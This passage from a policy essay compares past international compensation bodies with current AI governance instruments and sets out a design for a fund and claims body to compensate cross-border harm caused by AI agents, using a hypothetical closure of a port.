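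Under the Council of Europe's *Convention establishing an International Claims Commission for Ukraine* (2025), a commission would then decide the claims. Panels of three experts would recommend an amount and give reasons, and a council of nine to fifteen member governments or organisations would approve the recommendation or send it back. The commission would take Russia's responsibility for its wrongful acts as given. Its final decisions could not be appealed, and national courts could enforce them only if their country's law expressly permitted it.

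The convention needs 25 ratifications, from signatories that together account for at least half of the register's budget. It had 10 at the start of October, according to ZMINA's *Agreement on Compensation Commission for Ukraine ratified by only 10* (2026). Under the convention, Russia is expected to pay, and no other member has to. Russia can join only if it accepts responsibility and agrees to provide the money. Naiduk's *War compensations for Ukrainians* (2026) reported on 1 September that Ukrainians had still received no compensation.

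| | Proof of who caused the harm | Basis of responsibility | Source of money | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trail Smelter | Scientific measurements | Canada accepted it by treaty | Canada | $428,000 and controls on the smelter |
| Cosmos 954 | Soviet admissions, marked debris | Absolute liability under a treaty | Soviet Union | C$3 million |
| Kuwait | A public invasion | Security Council decision | Iraqi oil sales | $52.4 billion |
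| Ukraine | A public invasion, with a register of losses | Members accept it, Russia does not | None yet | No compensation by September 2026 |

The first three claims succeeded because responsibility was settled early and someone was willing or compelled to pay. The Ukrainian register is useful even without a payer, because it preserves evidence that might disappear before one is found. An AI claim would start from a weaker position than any of these, because nobody may know whose agent caused the harm and no treaty makes a state liable for it.

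### What exists for AI

The Council of Europe also has a treaty on AI, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law. It opened for signature in September 2024, and the United States, Britain and the EU signed it. It takes effect only after five ratifications, including at least three by Council of Europe members, and had not taken effect by the end of 2025.

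The treaty's members must provide accessible and effective remedies for human rights violations that result from AI. They must make sure records are kept, give affected people enough information to contest a decision, and let them complain to an authority. But each government can choose how to deal with private companies. The treaty excludes national defence and lets members exempt activities that protect national security. It also generally excludes research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. It doesn't set up a court, so members would settle disputes by negotiation. The port's lost income would probably not count as a human rights violation in any case.

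In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a regular Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel assesses research but has no power to investigate incidents. The panel and the Dialogue cover only non-military AI.

Three more recent initiatives are political. On 9 November 2026 six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which promises shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate". The Next Web reported that the Paris Call sets no deadlines or common risk limits, and that the United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed it (*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*). Two weeks later the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called for a global framework within a year, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree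 on AI oversight within a year*). Britain plans to use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*).

| | Legal duties | Findings of fact | Remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe AI convention | Yes, for members once it is in force | No international investigator | Members must provide their own |
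| UN scientific panel | None | General assessments, not individual incidents | None |
| UN Global Dialogue | None | None | None |
| Paris Call | Voluntary promises | Shared alerts, outside tests in some cases | None |
| Guterres's framework | Not yet written | Would have independent oversight | None announced |
| Manchester Compact | Not yet written | Would include independent checks | None announced |

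None of these would decide state B's claim. Shared alerts would help state B most, if they arrived early enough to get the agent switched off sooner. National systems for sharing such information are weak too. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30 per cent had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing information about near misses.

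### How an AI claims body could work

Tran considers a global compensation system for AI but chooses not to propose a specific institution because the political barriers are high. A modest design is still useful, since governments that agree to act after a disaster may have only a few months to choose a design.

**Who may claim.** Governments should file claims for their people and companies, as they did after the invasion of Kuwait, because a small claims body can't deal with millions of individuals. But a government may refuse to help its critics, or may have caused the harm itself, so approved charities and UN agencies should also be able to file. The claims body should take only large cross-border accidents, perhaps those that cause ten deaths or $100 million of damage outside the country where the AI system was run, and leave the rest to courts.

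A claimant should be able to claim first against the firm that ran the agent or developed the model, without proving fault. A separate claim against the firm's home state should require proof that the state directed the act or failed to take reasonable care. With separate claims, victims could be paid while governments were still arguing about blame.

Most of the evidence for a claim will be on the firm's computers in another country. Members should have to order firms to preserve their logs within a day of a request, and to let the body's technical staff examine them and rerun the model within two weeks. If a state refuses, the panel should be able to draw conclusions from the refusal. The ICJ took a similar approach in *Corfu Channel*, where it let Britain rely more freely on circumstantial evidence because Albania controlled the waters where the mines lay.

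**Standard of proof.** A claim for compensation should succeed if it is more likely right than wrong. Suppose, with invented figures, that ten $100 million claims each have a 70 per cent chance of being right. Paying them all would waste about $300 million on wrong claims, while refusing them all would leave genuine victims about $700 million short. A finding against a state should need clear and convincing evidence, the standard used in the Trail Smelter arbitration, because a mistake could lead to countermeasures against an innocent state.

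AI developers that sell in member countries should pay into a fund every year, as oil importers do for spills. The fund would pay victims first, then recover what it could from the developer, and from the state if the state was at fault. The Ukrainian commission has no such income, so its awards may go unpaid for years.

**How to enforce awards.** Members should promise that their courts will treat an award as a final judgment of their own. Under a 1965 treaty, more than 150 countries, including the United States and China, have already made this promise for money awards against governments in disputes with foreign investors. Courts still could not seize a state's embassies or most of its other public property, so a determined government could avoid paying. Albania did not settle the *Corfu Channel* award until the 1990s. It would be easier to make a firm pay, because members could exclude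 it from their markets until it did.

The accused firm and state would need due process too, including one appeal on large awards. The Kuwaiti and Ukrainian models have no such appeal, and a voluntary body that copied them would attract few members.

In the port case, the port's own neglect reduces the two parts of the loss differently. The first two days cost $120 million, and the last four cost $180 million after the deduction, so the fund would pay $300 million. It could recover $180 million from state A. If the firm could afford only $70 million of the remaining $120 million, the fund would bear the other $50 million.

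### Objections to a claims body

Governments may see foreign inspection of their companies as an attack on their sovereignty, but they would have agreed to it by joining, and the body would award money without telling members how to regulate AI. State B is also sovereign, and it did not consent to the agent closing its port. Nor can State A dismiss the loss by arguing that its AI industry does more good than harm overall. Schwartz and Berlin argue of pollution that a community may ask a member to bear a loss for the common good, but a separate state has no duty to bear one for its neighbour.

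Military secrecy is a harder problem. A government whose navy ran the agent would refuse to hand over the logs, and the AI treaty, the UN panel and the World Internet Conference's study all exclude military AI. The Cosmos 954 case suggests a partial solution, since the Soviet Union paid even though the satellite was military. Under absolute liability, Canada had to prove only where the debris came from. An AI claims body could let a state pay for the damage without explaining the operation or admitting fault. But developers can remove or fake any identifying marks in software, so this works only if investigators can trace the agent some other way. Attacks during a war would need a separate settlement, as in Kuwait and Ukraine.

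The United States and China can each veto a Security Council decision, so their rivalry rules out the Kuwaiti route. Neither is likely to let a foreign panel judge it while both are racing to build stronger models. Tran expects this kind of competition to obstruct collective action, but also sees a narrow chance of cooperation after a shock that no country can handle alone. Hostile states have set up claims bodies before. In 1981, just after the hostage crisis, the United States and Iran created a tribunal in The Hague to decide their citizens' claims, with $1 billion of frozen Iranian money set aside to pay Americans. Experts from Chinese AI companies and a co-leader from Cambridge also worked together on the World Internet Conference's study, although joint research does not commit anyone to pay compensation.

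A smaller group could start without either power, although this would leave out the two states whose conduct matters most. It could not make findings against those states, but it could collect contributions from their companies that sell in its members' markets. The companies might leave a small market rather than contribute, so the group would need the EU or several other large economies.

Poorer states might not be able to afford to use the body. Tran points out that governments differ widely in their ability to audit AI systems, and that weak oversight in one country can expose others to harm. The body's own investigators would help most, because they could examine the logs for a country without AI specialists. The fund should also pay for lawyers and translators.

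Equal access would still not produce equal awards. A port that loses $3 million a day would get a twentieth of what state B's port gets for the same six days, even if the whole country depends on it for food. Business losses have to be valued this way, or the fund would pay more than the victims lost. The fund could pay the same minimum everywhere for deaths and serious injuries, before compensating any company.
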